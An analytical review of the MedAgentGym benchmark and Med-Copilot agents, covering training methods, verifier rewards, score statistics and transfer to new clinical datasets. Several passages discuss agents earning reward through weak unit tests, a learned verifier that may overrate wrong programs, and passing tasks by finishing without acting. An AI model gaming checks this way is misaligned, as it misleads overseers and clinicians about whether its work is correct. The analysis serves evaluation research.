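The unit tests that o3-mini wrote for BioCoder's training tasks only had to run without error, so a wrong function might still pass them.

A test can run without error and still pass a faulty function. For example, a function might be meant to return the reverse complement of a DNA sequence, which is the sequence of the opposite strand read in its own direction (A pairs with T, and C with G). An invented test might use GAATTC, a familiar sequence because a common laboratory enzyme cuts DNA there. GAATTC is its own reverse complement, so a function that returns its input unchanged passes the test. With the input AACG, the correct output is CGTT, so the faulty function fails. An agent rewarded for the faulty function would have learned to ignore which strand a sequence comes from, and a genetic variant read from the wrong strand can look like a different variant.

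If the expected outputs come from running the reference function, they reproduce any mistake in it, and a correct solution fails. One way to look for weak tests is to break the reference function on purpose, for instance by removing a line or reversing a comparison, and see whether any test fails. Xu and colleagues report only the check for errors.

This affects training more than the published scores, because BioCoder's test portion has its original test cases. An agent could therefore earn rewards for faulty functions in training and then lose points for them in the final test.

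### A verifier that estimates success without the answer

Exact match needs a reference answer, which a hospital asking a new question doesn't have. Xu and colleagues therefore also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, to judge whether an attempt has succeeded. The trained model takes a whole trajectory as input, including the task, the code, the results and any error messages, and outputs YES or NO.

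The score comes from how strongly the model favors one word over the other. Before it produces a word, a language model gives every candidate a number called a logit. With *l*<sub>y</sub> for YES and *l*<sub>n</sub> for NO, the estimated probability of success is

$$r = \frac{e^{l_y}}{e^{l_y} + e^{l_n}}$$

If the logits are 2.0 and 0.5, the score is 0.82. Only the difference matters, so 5.0 and 3.5 would give the same result.

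The verifier's training data combined 2,742 trajectories from GPT-4.1-mini with 2,939 from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself. The mixture balanced successes and failures, and it included the kinds of mistakes the smaller model makes. If the success labels came from the environment's check, as seems likely, the verifier also learned from that check's false passes. For example, a program that counted rows and happened to print 3 would have been labeled a success.

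Xu and colleagues tested the verifier by having an agent attempt each task up to 16 times. With one attempt, the agent solved 17.0% of the tasks. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct for 45.0% of the tasks, which is the upper limit for any method of choosing among them. Choosing the attempt that the verifier scored highest solved 41.7%, so the verifier chose a correct attempt on about 93% of the tasks that had one. Choosing at random would solve only about 17%, so the verifier clearly helps. It would be useful to know how it compares with submitting the most common answer, which requires no extra model.

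Xu and colleagues take the small gap between 45.0% and 41.7% as a sign that the verifier could supply the reward for PPO or GRPO. This goes beyond what the experiment shows. The other 55% of tasks had no correct attempt, so the verifier's scores on them could not change the result, but those scores would matter a great deal in training.

Under exact match, a group of four failures leaves the policy unchanged. Suppose the learned verifier scores the same four failures 0.10, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.12. The scores are correctly low, but their mean is 0.11 and their standard deviation is 0.01, so GRPO assigns advantages of −1, +1, −1 and +1. A meaningless difference of 0.02 then moves the policy as strongly as a group with two real successes and two real failures. Even a verifier that is excellent at picking the best of 16 attempts can produce such updates on every task the agent can't solve.

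Training also changes the attempts that the verifier judges. The 17.0% starting rate matches that of the untrained 7B model, whose trajectories the verifier was trained on. As the policy improves, it produces programs unlike the ones in those trajectories, and training will reinforce any that score highly, including wrong programs that the verifier overrates. The same problem arises with judge models that score open-ended clinical answers.

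Xu and colleagues did use the verifier to choose training pairs for DPO. Each of the 4,298 pairs combined the highest-scoring correct attempt and the lowest-scoring incorrect attempt on the same task. Performance improved, but by less in each later round. The verifier only ranked attempts within the correct and incorrect groups, so a wrong program could not become the preferred example just because it scored high. The later ICLR poster also reports gains from PPO and GRPO but does not specify whether the reward came from exact match or the learned verifier, so those gains are not yet evidence that the verifier works as a reward.

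## Does training on executable tasks raise performance on those tasks?

Training on executable tasks greatly improves performance on those tasks. Xu and colleagues trained two open models in MedAgentGym and called the resulting agents Med-Copilot. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, raised its average score on the eight internal test sets from 16.89 to 62.17 with the most successful training method. Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model's successful attempts. It is less clear how much reinforcement learning contributed, and how much of the improvement reflects medical or programming skill rather than familiarity with these datasets.

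Running code can also improve answers without any training, so that effect has to be separated out first.

### What running code adds without training

Xu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo attempt the same kinds of problems with and without code. It did better with code on the MIMIC-III and eICU record questions and on MedCalcBench's calculations. The model's weights did not change, so the improvement came from the interpreter. This agrees with the EHRAgent experiment, in which replacing code with plain-language plans cut the success rate on MIMIC-III by more than half.

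Performance also fell substantially on every group of tasks when Xu and colleagues removed the debugging action, which explains errors so that the agent can repair them. GPT-4.1-mini writes these explanations, so the agent may have done worse because it lacked information about the error or because it lacked help from a stronger model. Giving the agent Python's own error messages instead would separate the two causes. This matters to a hospital that wants to keep everything on its own machines, because it would have to replace GPT-4.1-mini with a local model or do without the explanations.

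Feedback is only useful if the agent changes its approach. GPT-4.1 had the highest average score of the models that Xu and colleagues tested without further training, but 50.39% of its errors were loops, repeating the same action through the final turns. *Beyond the Knowledge Limit*, Lanham's summary of the project, lists the remaining errors as 30.39% runtime errors, 15.22% compile errors and 4.00% others. If that list is complete, it has no category for programs that run normally but return a wrong answer, a common failure of EHRAgent. The analysis covers only GPT-4.1, so it doesn't show whether training makes an agent less likely to get stuck in a loop.

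Performance on MIMIC-III declined when Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4-based agents ready-made functions for loading tables, filtering rows, retrieving values, doing arithmetic, calculating dates and running database queries. They attribute this to the model writing more flexible code when fixed functions don't constrain it. The final program in the potassium example, with its conditions on capitalization and dates, takes only a few lines of Python, but an agent using a simple filter function would have to work around the function's limits. The comparison covers one dataset and one family of models, so a model that is worse at programming might still benefit from such tools.

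An interpreter isn't enough by itself. The untrained 7B model averaged 16.89 with the interpreter and the debugging action. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a sister model trained for programming, scored slightly lower, at 14.65. Xu and colleagues conclude that neither coding models nor medical models have the right combination of skills, but for coding models this holds only at the smaller size. The 14B coding model scored 32.89 and its general-purpose counterpart 20.12, so general programming training did help at that size, though far less than training in the environment.

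### How Xu and colleagues trained Med-Copilot

Xu and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In the first stage, they used SFT to train these models to imitate 2,137 successful trajectories from a teacher model, GPT-4.1-mini. Their computing budget, not a shortage of tasks, determined this number. The project's instructions for repeating the work, MedAgentGym's *Running Experiments on CLI*, include a script for this stage that makes five passes through the data.

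The second stage was DPO on 1,646 pairs from GPT-4.1-mini's attempts and 2,939 pairs collected online. Each pair consists of successful code and faulty code that share the opening part of the attempt.

Xu and colleagues added PPO and GRPO for the ICLR 2026 version. The table gives the average over the eight test sets, with the gain over the untrained model in brackets.

| Training | 7B model | 14B model |
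|---|---|---|
| None | 16.89 | 20.12 |
| SFT | 53.87 (+36.98) | 63.92 (+43.80) |
| DPO without SFT | 45.04 (+28.15) | 60.25 (+40.13) |
| SFT, then DPO | 59.90 (+43.02) | 66.37 (+46.25) |
| PPO | 57.96 (+41.07) | 69.56 (+49.44) |
| GRPO | 62.17 (+45.28) | 71.42 (+51.30) |

The gains are in percentage points, although Xu and colleagues write them with a percent sign in the ICLR abstract, as +43.02% and +45.28%. The percent sign could suggest that the score rose by less than half, when it more than tripled. The first preprint reported slightly smaller gains because it used a starting average of 17.43. The ICLR version uses 16.89, which is the correct average of the eight starting scores.

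SFT alone produces a gain equal to 82% of GRPO's total gain for the 7B model and 85% for the 14B model. The ICLR abstract attributes a gain of 43.02 points to offline reinforcement learning, which is misleading because the run used SFT followed by DPO, and 36.98 of those points came from SFT. The ICLR results table labels this run simply "+DPO", although the preprint shows that DPO without SFT reached only 45.04.

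Xu and colleagues don't specify in the ICLR results whether PPO and GRPO started from the untrained model or from the SFT model. If they started from the SFT model, GRPO added 8.30 points to the 7B model's score. If they started from the untrained model, GRPO produced the entire 45.28-point gain without a teacher's trajectories, which would be a much more impressive result. Starting from the SFT model seems more likely, though this is a guess. The "+DPO" row includes an SFT stage that its label omits, and an untrained agent that fails most tasks gives GRPO few groups with both successes and failures to learn from.

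### Which tasks improved

The average conceals large differences between datasets. These are the 7B model's scores:

| Dataset | Test tasks | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 581 | 13.08 | 57.83 | 64.13 | 66.10 | 68.21 |
| eICU | 610 | 15.57 | 61.48 | 66.91 | 67.25 | 68.73 |
| TREQS | 995 | 12.76 | 72.66 | 72.02 | 73.88 | 70.50 |
| MedCalcBench | 1,046 | 25.91 | 89.06 | 90.06 | 74.52 | 92.33 |
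| MedAgentBench | 59 | 30.36 | 50.85 | 52.54 | 51.33 | 55.87 |
| BioCoder | 156 | 21.79 | 28.33 | 34.62 | 32.71 | 37.40 |
| BioDSBench | 49 | 10.20 | 55.10 | 69.39 | 65.47 | 71.11 |
| EHRSHOT | 15 | 5.42 | 15.62 | 29.55 | 32.40 | 33.18 |

Imitation raised scores most on the record questions and the calculations. These tasks follow a regular procedure that a model can learn from examples, such as finding the right table, joining it to another and filtering the result. Each BioCoder task requires a different function, and the score there rose by only 6.54 points.

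DPO helped more on tasks where SFT had helped less. Applied after SFT, it added 14.29 points on BioDSBench and 13.93 on EHRSHOT, but only 1.00 on MedCalcBench, and the TREQS score fell slightly. DPO alone scored higher than SFT on BioCoder, BioDSBench and EHRSHOT, but far lower on record questions and calculations. The way the pairs were built may explain part of this. Each pair contrasts a faulty program with a working one, which is useful training for tasks that mostly involve repairing code. In a record question, most of the actions are requests for information. Many of these requests probably come in the opening that both responses in a pair share, so DPO doesn't directly teach the agent to make better ones.

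The oddest result is on MedCalcBench, where the model scored 74.52 after PPO and 89.06 after SFT. The gap is about 152 of the 1,046 test tasks, far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of tasks. If PPO started from the SFT model, it made the model worse at calculation while improving its answers on MIMIC-III and eICU. If PPO started from the untrained model, the model just learned calculation less well from PPO than it did from SFT.

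The 14B model shows no such fall, scoring 94.36 on MedCalcBench after SFT and 94.86 after PPO, so the problem isn't inherent in PPO. The smaller model's fall could be due to an unlucky training run, a poor setting for that model or a critic that estimated rewards badly. Xu and colleagues don't report repeated runs or the PPO model's calculation errors, either of which would help identify the cause.

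The choice of average also affects how much reinforcement learning appears to contribute. When all datasets count equally, GRPO leads SFT by 8.30 points at 7B, but about half of that lead comes from BioDSBench and EHRSHOT, which together have 64 of the 3,511 test tasks. If each dataset is instead weighted by its number of tasks, the untrained model scores 17.8, SFT 70.3, PPO 69.1 and GRPO 74.5. SFT then accounts for 93% of GRPO's total gain, and PPO is slightly worse than SFT alone. Equal weights make sense for someone who wants an agent with a broad range of skills. The task-weighted figures are more informative for someone who mainly needs record queries, and they make the case for reinforcement learning look weaker.

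### More trajectories and self-generated ones

SFT improved the performance of all four open models that Xu and colleagues trained, which varied in size. When they trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the trajectories, performance rose at each step. These results suggest that sampling more attempts from the teacher would have brought further gains. However, a quarter of the set is only about 530 trajectories, so the results cover a narrow range and don't show how soon the gains would level off.

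Using a teacher model is expensive and may conflict with the rules on patient data, so Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model could improve from its own attempts. They sampled attempts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept the successful ones and used 1,000 of them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then ran two rounds of DPO on pairs ranked by a verifier, taken from eight new attempts at each task. SFT brought the largest gain, and the DPO rounds added less.

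This is some of the best evidence that the environment contributes to learning, because the model was not copying a stronger model's programs. However, it still had help from GPT-4.1-mini, which explained the model's errors and produced some of the trajectories used to train the verifier that ranked its attempts.

Xu and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns to the model having less room to explore as the remaining tasks get harder. This is consistent with how the pairs are formed. As with GRPO's groups, the model learns nothing from a task when all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, and a model that solves a task 5% of the time will fail all eight in about 66% of cases. Further rounds of the same procedure keep training the model on tasks it can already sometimes solve, so progress on the others needs a teacher, easier versions of the tasks or many more attempts.

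### Imitation, format and the habits of a dataset

SFT can raise a model's score without teaching it any medicine or making it a better programmer. The model has to write its actions as structured text that the parser accepts, and print a final value in the expected form. If the model often failed at this before SFT, a few hundred examples could raise its score a great deal by teaching it these formats.

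Trouble with the response format may explain part of the untrained 7B model's low score on MedCalcBench. It scored 25.91, while Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model with about a quarter as many parameters, scored 46.24. The larger model is unlikely to have known so much less about medical formulas. For one version of the training, the MedAgentGym instructions also describe a short SFT stage on 100 random samples "to briefly learn the response style and format" before DPO.

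In the verifier experiment, the untrained model produced at least one correct answer on far more tasks when given 16 attempts than when given one. Some of those successes may have been lucky, but the model could evidently already solve many of the tasks some of the time, and training could raise its score by making those successes more reliable.

Learning the answer format can't explain all of the improvement. A model should learn the format from its first few hundred examples, yet scores kept rising as Xu and colleagues added more trajectories. Average performance after SFT was also higher than the 45.0% that the verifier experiment reached with 16 attempts. The most direct test would be to train a control model on correctly formatted attempts that ended in wrong answers. The control's improvement would roughly show how much format contributes. Xu and colleagues don't report such a control,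 or the share of attempts that ended in a readable answer before and after training.

Between format and real skill there is a third possibility, which is that the model learned each dataset's conventions. This would help explain how students came to outperform their teacher:

| Model | MedCalcBench | TREQS | BioDSBench | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, the teacher | 84.36 | 69.75 | 63.47 | 61.72 |
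| 7B after SFT | 89.06 | 72.66 | 55.10 | 53.87 |
| 14B after SFT | 94.36 | 76.38 | 89.80 | 63.92 |

The teacher had no training on these tasks. Its students trained only on attempts that matched the stored answers, so every example used a unit, rounding rule or reading of the question that the verifier accepted. For a kidney-function estimate, doctors may use a patient's actual weight or an ideal weight based on height. If the reference answers always use one, a student can learn to do the same without knowing when that choice is appropriate. Keeping only matching attempts can also teach better methods, since wrong programs are usually less likely to match. The scores alone don't show how much the students learned better methods and how much they learned the verifier's conventions.

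The BioDSBench result should be read with particular caution because the benchmark's tasks appear to have been split randomly into training and test sets. If several tasks came from the same published study, related questions with the same data files and column names could have ended up in both sets. Splitting by study would show whether the score of 89.80 reflects a general ability to analyze biomedical data.

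The 14B model's score on EHRSHOT rose from 4.45 to 59.05 after GRPO. Because EHRSHOT has the same 15 tasks in training and testing, this gain is best understood as improvement on familiar programming problems. It could still be useful to a hospital that runs the same 15 predictions every month. Results on datasets outside the training set are much weaker, especially for the agents trained with SFT and DPO.

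### How much a single test task is worth

On MedCalcBench, one extra correct answer raises the score by less than 0.1 points. On the small test sets, the effect is much larger:

- On MedAgentBench, with 59 tasks, one task is worth 1.69 points, or 0.21 points of the eight-set average.
- On BioDSBench, with 49 tasks, one task is worth 2.04 points, or 0.26 points of the average.
- On EHRSHOT, with 15 tasks, one program that goes from a failed run to perfect predictions is worth 6.67 points, or 0.83 points of the average.

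DPO raised the 7B model's MedAgentBench score from 50.85 to 52.54, or from 30 correct tasks to 31. A one-task gain is almost no evidence about whether DPO makes an agent better at placing orders. On BioDSBench, the model improved more substantially, from 27 of the 49 tasks to 34, but the 95% confidence interval for the higher score is roughly 55% to 80%. By comparison, SFT gained 260 tasks on MIMIC-III, which is too large an increase to reasonably attribute to chance.

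It is harder to tell which of the later training methods is better. Random variation in which tasks were chosen gives the 7B average a standard error of about 1.3 points from the seven pass-or-fail datasets alone. If the scores are treated as independent, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.8 points. GRPO's 2.27-point lead over the combination of SFT and DPO is therefore too small to show that it is the better method. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would be more precise, but that requires the individual results.

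These calculations leave out variation between training runs. Reinforcement learning can give noticeably different results when repeated with different random seeds, and Xu and colleagues report no spread for any of the scores. Some of the PPO and GRPO scores may be averages of several runs, because they don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks. GRPO's 71.11 on BioDSBench, for example, would be 34.84 tasks out of 49. If so, the number of runs and the range of their results would help show how much the scores vary.

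Choosing among saved versions of a model by their test results may also have raised the scores. In the preprint, Xu and colleagues describe the Med-Copilot scores in their main comparison as its "best test-set performance", and the published SFT script uses a file named `test.parquet` for validation. The quoted phrase could mean only that they reported their best training method. But if they did choose versions by test results, the chosen version's score would somewhat overstate its performance. The effect would be negligible on a thousand calculations and could reach several points on 49 data-analysis tasks, but it could not explain a 37-point gain from SFT.

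### Comparisons with engineers and commercial models

Xu and colleagues had engineers attempt 83 test tasks as a human baseline. The engineers were doctoral candidates with more than six years of experience in fields such as biomedical engineering and database work. On 52 structured tasks, which included record questions, medical calculations and sample-size calculations, they succeeded 75% of the time and averaged 7.6 minutes. On 31 open-ended tasks, their average score was 45% and they took 34 minutes.

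The engineers attempted too few tasks for a detailed comparison with the model. They got 5 of 7 medical calculations right (71%), while the 14B model reached 95.81% after GRPO. With seven tasks, the engineers' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. They also solved all 6 of their MedAgentBench tasks, while the same model scored 57.41%. Because they were engineers, their results are weak evidence of how a doctor or hospital pharmacist would perform.

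On BioDSBench, the engineers spent an average of 65 minutes on each of three tasks and matched none of the stored answers, while the 14B model scored 94.78% on the full test set after GRPO. The tasks may be very difficult for people, or the expected output may depend on choices that someone who hasn't seen similar examples is unlikely to make. The second explanation would also fit the model's large lead over its teacher. Reviewing the engineers' rejected answers could distinguish between the two explanations and would be quick, since there are only three tasks.

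The commercial model GPT-4o (August 2024 version) averaged 48.75, below even the 7B model with SFT alone. GPT-4.1 (April 2025) averaged 70.15, slightly below the 14B model's 71.42 after GRPO. Neither commercial model is a current frontier model, and neither had trained on these datasets. Their scores therefore show what a hospital could get from a general model without preparation, but not what the same training would do for a stronger model.

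The trained 14B model's overall lead over GPT-4.1 also depends on very few tasks, since five fewer correct answers on BioDSBench would erase it. The trained model was 27.43 points ahead on that dataset and 28.88 points behind on EHRSHOT. On the other six datasets, the two models were within five points of each other except on MedCalcBench, where the trained model led by 9.58. But a hospital that can't send records to an outside company may care more that a 14B model running locally came within a point of GPT-4.1 on MIMIC-III and scored somewhat higher on eICU and TREQS.

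## Do the gains carry over to new tasks and to clinical work?

Xu and colleagues' training with SFT and DPO more than tripled their agents' average score on the eight internal test sets, but on datasets outside that training, the agents did about as well as the models they started from. Gains from online reinforcement learning may carry over better, but the evidence is uncertain. The tests use stored or simulated records, so they can't show whether such agents help doctors or patients.

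### Scores on the four external datasets

| Agent | EHR-SeqSQL | EHRCon | MIMIC-Extract | N-PowerAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 42.20 | 27.20 | 1.34 | 11.66 | 20.60 |
| 7B, SFT | 42.40 | 28.80 | 1.95 | 10.48 | 20.91 |
| 7B, DPO | 42.60 | 26.20 | 4.19 | 12.23 | 21.31 |
| 7B, SFT then DPO | 43.40 | 23.00 | 2.14 | 14.82 | 20.84 |
| 14B, untrained | 46.40 | 39.20 | 4.51 | 21.57 | 27.92 |
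| 14B, SFT then DPO | 42.20 | 40.80 | 2.75 | 25.89 | 27.91 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 69.00 | 45.00 | 9.24 | 23.59 | 36.71 |
| GPT-4o | 58.40 | 35.79 | 9.82 | 20.71 | 34.69 |

EHR-SeqSQL should be the easiest of the four to transfer to, because it has the same 17 tables as the MIMIC-III training questions. SFT followed by DPO raised the 7B model's score by 51 points on the MIMIC-III test questions but by only 1.2 points on EHR-SeqSQL, or six of the 500 tasks. The 14B model got 21 fewer EHR-SeqSQL tasks right after training than before. This suggests that the training did not mainly teach the models to navigate these tables, since that should have helped on both sets.

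Before training, the same 7B model solved 42.20% of the EHR-SeqSQL tasks but only 13.08% of the MIMIC-III tasks, so its low MIMIC-III score can't be due simply to weak Python or unfamiliar tables. Easier questions might explain the higher starting score on EHR-SeqSQL, but an agent that had become good at querying these tables should have improved on easier questions too. Much of the training gain probably came from learning how the MIMIC-III questions are worded and what form the answers should take. EHR-SeqSQL may also understate the agent's skill, because its questions come in sequence and the agent never practiced keeping track of earlier ones.

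Most of the other changes in the table are too small to interpret. The 7B model's fall on EHRCon is about one and a half standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. On N-PowerAI, the 14B model gained about 4 points, or 10 of 240 tasks, but the 240 tasks are variants of only 12 originals. If each original has 20 variants, solving every variant of one more original would add over 8 points, which is more than the model gained. The MIMIC-Extract scores are all close to zero, probably because few attempts produced a readable file of predictions.

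Qwen3-14B, a newer general model not trained in MedAgentGym, averaged 36.71 on the external datasets, nearly 9 points more than the trained 14B agent. On the internal test sets, it scored 35 points lower than that agent. The trained agent would therefore have been the better choice for a hospital only if the hospital's questions resembled the training data.

None of these datasets contains records from a new hospital, so even a large gain on them would be weak evidence about performance at one. Hospitals can store the same facts differently. In eICU, a prescription is a single string such as "clopidogrel bisulfate 75 mg po tabs", while MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, has separate columns for the drug, the amount and the unit.

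Lee, Chay and colleagues (2026), in *From Conversation to Query Execution*, found that strong models have often memorized the table layouts of these popular databases and can write queries without inspecting the tables. They therefore renamed every table and column in their benchmark. Renaming the columns in EHR-SeqSQL would be an easy way to test how much an agent like Med-Copilot depends on the original layout.

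### After online reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues suggested in their first version that PPO and a better mixture of training data might improve transfer. The abstract of the ICLR version describes the resulting agents as competitive with GPT-4o, but neither the abstract nor the conference poster gives scores on the external datasets. Lanham's summary of the project lists external scores for the 14B model of 37.32 after PPO and 47.02 after GRPO. The GRPO score would put the agent 12 points above GPT-4o and 4 below GPT-4.1.

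Those two numbers need confirmation from the tables in the ICLR paper. Lanham's other scores agree with the published ones, though his summary also lists TREQS, a set of database questions, under predictive modeling. He gives no breakdown by dataset, which matters because MIMIC-Extract has only three tasks but counts for a quarter of the average. If GRPO taught the agent to submit working prediction files with 81% accuracy on those three tasks, and changed nothing else, the average would rise from 27.92 to 47.02. This is plausible, since GRPO raised the same model's score on EHRSHOT, which has similar tasks, by more than 50 points.

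Lanham concludes that DPO produces a "brittle specialist", but poor transfer was not specific to DPO in the first version's results. The 7B model trained with SFT alone transferred just as poorly, and the one trained with DPO alone had the highest external average of the four 7B agents.

### Why fresh attempts might transfer better

An agent that imitates a teacher practices only in situations the teacher encountered. On a new dataset it will make its own mistakes, and the teacher's stored trajectories may not show how to recover from them. An agent that trains on its own fresh attempts makes those mistakes during training, so it can learn which of its repairs work.

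GRPO is also less likely to reinforce irrelevant habits. Suppose all four attempts at the potassium question begin by loading the same table in the same way, and one attempt succeeds. That opening step gets an advantage of +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which adds up to zero. Only the steps that differ between the successful attempt and the failures change much. SFT trains only on the successful attempt, so it raises the probability of everything in it, including habits that suit one database but not another. However, the scoring rule, including its rounding conventions, still influences what the model learns from fresh attempts.

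*Med-U1* (2025), which trained models to answer medical questions in text without running code, provides some evidence that gains from reinforcement learning carry over to new tasks. Reinforcement learning outperformed supervised fine-tuning (SFT), particularly on tasks from outside the training data, by up to 9 percentage points for a 3B model. *Med-U1* attributes this advantage to models learning how to solve problems by working from their own outputs, whereas imitation fits them to the annotated data. The result doesn't show that the same holds for agents that take many steps.

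Qiao and colleagues ran a more relevant comparison in MedUIGym, where the agent operates a simulated hospital record by mouse and keyboard. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on tasks from eight sources and tested them on tasks from nine others. DPO, PPO and GRPO all started from the same SFT model and used the same 2,000 additional tasks, so differences between their scores reflect the training method better than in MedAgentGym. On the nine test sources, the 9B model averaged 13.1 before training, 18.7 after SFT, 18.6 after DPO, 18.9 after PPO and 22.2 after GRPO. The 4B model's averages, in the same order, were 13.1, 12.2, 11.8, 12.7 and 18.6.

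GRPO did best at both sizes. PPO also learns from fresh attempts, but it added no more than half a point to the SFT score, so fresh attempts alone don't guarantee transfer. Two of the nine sources ask for predictions about a patient, and the averages look different once those are separated from the rest:

| Training | 4B, prediction | 4B, other seven | 9B, prediction | 9B, other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
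| None | 33.7 | 7.2 | 42.1 | 4.8 |
| SFT | 40.9 | 4.0 | 63.2 | 6.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 38.1 | 4.3 | 59.9 | 6.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 43.0 | 4.1 | 64.4 | 5.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 55.2 | 8.1 | 71.1 | 8.2 |

The two prediction sources account for about 70% of the 9B model's gain from GRPO and nearly 90% of the 4B model's. In one, the agent uses data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict whether a patient will die in the hospital. The score is plain accuracy, and runs that end in an error count as zero. An agent could therefore score higher by finishing more often or by predicting survival for nearly everyone, without getting better at identifying which patients will die.

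On the other seven sources, most of GRPO's lead over SFT comes from MedAgentBench v2, where the 4B model fell from 33.3% to 12.7% after SFT and returned to 33.0% after GRPO. Mantravadi and colleagues found that an agent could pass up to 41.7% of tasks in the two versions of MedAgentBench by finishing without acting, which may explain why the untrained 4B model did better on v2 than two general 27B models. Qiao and colleagues corrected some of the graders they took over, so fewer tasks may be passable this way in MedUIGym. Still, the recovery after GRPO is weak evidence that the agent got better at placing orders.

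The clearest transfer in MedUIGym is on EHR-SeqSQL, where SFT alone raised the 9B model's score from 0% to 15.8% and GRPO then raised it to 16.3%. As in MedAgentGym, the training data included questions about MIMIC-III. On PhysicianBench, which has long clinical workflows, both models scored 0% before training and after every kind of training.

### Models specialized in medicine or code

Xu and colleagues tested several models in MedAgentGym that had been trained on medical knowledge or programming, without training them further. These models should do well if either skill transfers easily to this kind of work. The table compares them with similar general models on record questions (the average of MIMIC-III, eICU and TREQS) and on MedCalcBench.

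| Specialist | Record questions, specialist | Record questions, general model | Calculation, specialist | Calculation, general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B (medical) | 6.4 | 13.8 | 38.1 | 25.9 |
| m1-7B-23K (medical) | 7.8 | 13.8 | 28.2 | 25.9 |
| MedReason-8B (medical) | 9.3 | 20.3 | 43.3 | 27.5 |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 14.5 | 27.0 | 41.9 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (code) | 11.8 | 13.8 | 24.6 | 25.9 |
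| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (code) | 40.6 | 15.9 | 33.8 | 27.4 |

All four medical models did much worse than their general counterparts on record questions, and three of the four did better on calculations. Medical training could improve calculations because they depend partly on remembering the right formula. Record questions depend more on following a long prompt, writing each action in the required structure and changing approach after a bad result. Xu and colleagues suggest that tuning on medical questions may weaken general skills such as following instructions. Counting how many of the medical models' failures were unreadable actions and how many were wrong queries would test this.

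The pattern has exceptions. MedReason-8B averaged slightly higher than its general counterpart across all eight datasets, because its gains on calculation and bioinformatics outweighed its losses on record questions. The larger coding model also beat its general counterpart, mostly because it did better on record questions.

It is unknown whether learning to query records affects how well a model answers ordinary medical questions. Xu and colleagues left those questions out of their tests because they don't require code. Med-Copilot may have lost some of its starting model's medical knowledge while learning to query records, just as the medical models seem to have lost skill with records while learning medicine. A hospital would want to know whether that happened before letting the agent interpret the results of its own queries.

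### Solving a task once and solving it every time

An agent with an average success rate of 80% might always solve the same 80% of tasks, or it might solve each task four times out of five. A doctor could learn which tasks to give the first kind of agent, but would not know which attempts by the second kind to trust.

Two measures separate these cases. Pass@*k* is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts, and Pass^*k* is the share that it solves in all *k*. For a single task that the agent solves with probability *p*, and with independent attempts,

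$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{Pass}^k = p^k$$

An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task on every attempt has a Pass@5 of 99.97% and a Pass^5 of 33%. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 80% on both.

Lee and colleagues tested agents on EHR-ChatQA, a benchmark of 366 tasks about records from MIMIC-IV and eICU. A language model plays a hospital employee who begins with a vague question, and the agent has to find out what the employee wants. For example, "How many emergency patients are there?" could refer to the urgency of the admission or to patients who arrived through the emergency room. The employee's words may also differ from those in the database. A search for Lopressor, a brand name, will find nothing if the table has only the generic name, metoprolol tartrate. MedAgentGym's questions are fully specified, so its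 agents don't practice asking for clarification.

In 286 incremental tasks, the employee adds conditions one at a time. In 80 adaptive tasks, the goal changes depending on what the agent finds, for example when the requested drug doesn't appear and the employee asks about another in the same class. Each of seven models attempted every task five times. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model and task type | Average | At least one of five | All five | Gap |
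|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, incremental | 81.3 | 96.5 | 57.7 | 38.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, incremental | 73.3 | 91.3 | 47.6 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, incremental | 58.7 | 87.4 | 25.5 | 61.9 |
| o4-mini, adaptive | 35.8 | 66.2 | 7.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, adaptive | 30.0 | 65.0 | 3.8 | 61.2 |

o4-mini solved 276 of the incremental tasks at least once but only 165 every time. On the other 111, the employee got the right answer on some attempts but not others. If every task had been equally hard, an average of 81.3% would have given a Pass^5 of about 36%, so o4-mini evidently solves some tasks consistently. Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 52 of the 80 adaptive tasks at least once but only three every time. Some of this variation comes from the simulated employee, who words the requests differently in each conversation, as real employees do.

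Newer models are also inconsistent across repeated attempts. On a sample of MedUIGym's external tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 45.4% with one attempt and 78.8% at least once in 16 attempts, but only 11.3% in all 16. In *PhysicianBench*, where agents use tool calls, the best results were 46% of tasks completed and 28% solved reliably across repeated attempts.

Pass@*k* is only useful in practice if someone can recognize the correct attempt. A programmer can often do this by running tests. A doctor who receives the counts 41, 41, 57, 0 and 41 has no easy way to know which is right, although the disagreement is a warning. Running each query several times and passing it to a person when the answers differ would catch many unreliable results, but it would take several times the compute and miss any mistake the agent makes every time.

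Reinforcement learning could improve reliability, because GRPO learns most from tasks that the agent solves on some attempts and fails on others, as o4-mini did on 111 tasks. The published tables for Med-Copilot give only average success, so they don't show whether its reliability improved. Reporting Pass^5 before and after training would show this and would require no new tasks.

### From correct records to better care

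An agent could do correct work in a record system, such as ordering the right dose of potassium for the right patient. It could also help clinicians make better decisions, and it could improve patients' outcomes, for example by preventing dangerous heart rhythms. A benchmark can check whether the order is correct. To measure the effect on decisions, researchers need to compare clinicians who have the agent with similar clinicians who don't, preferably assigned at random. To measure the effect on outcomes, they also need to follow the patients.

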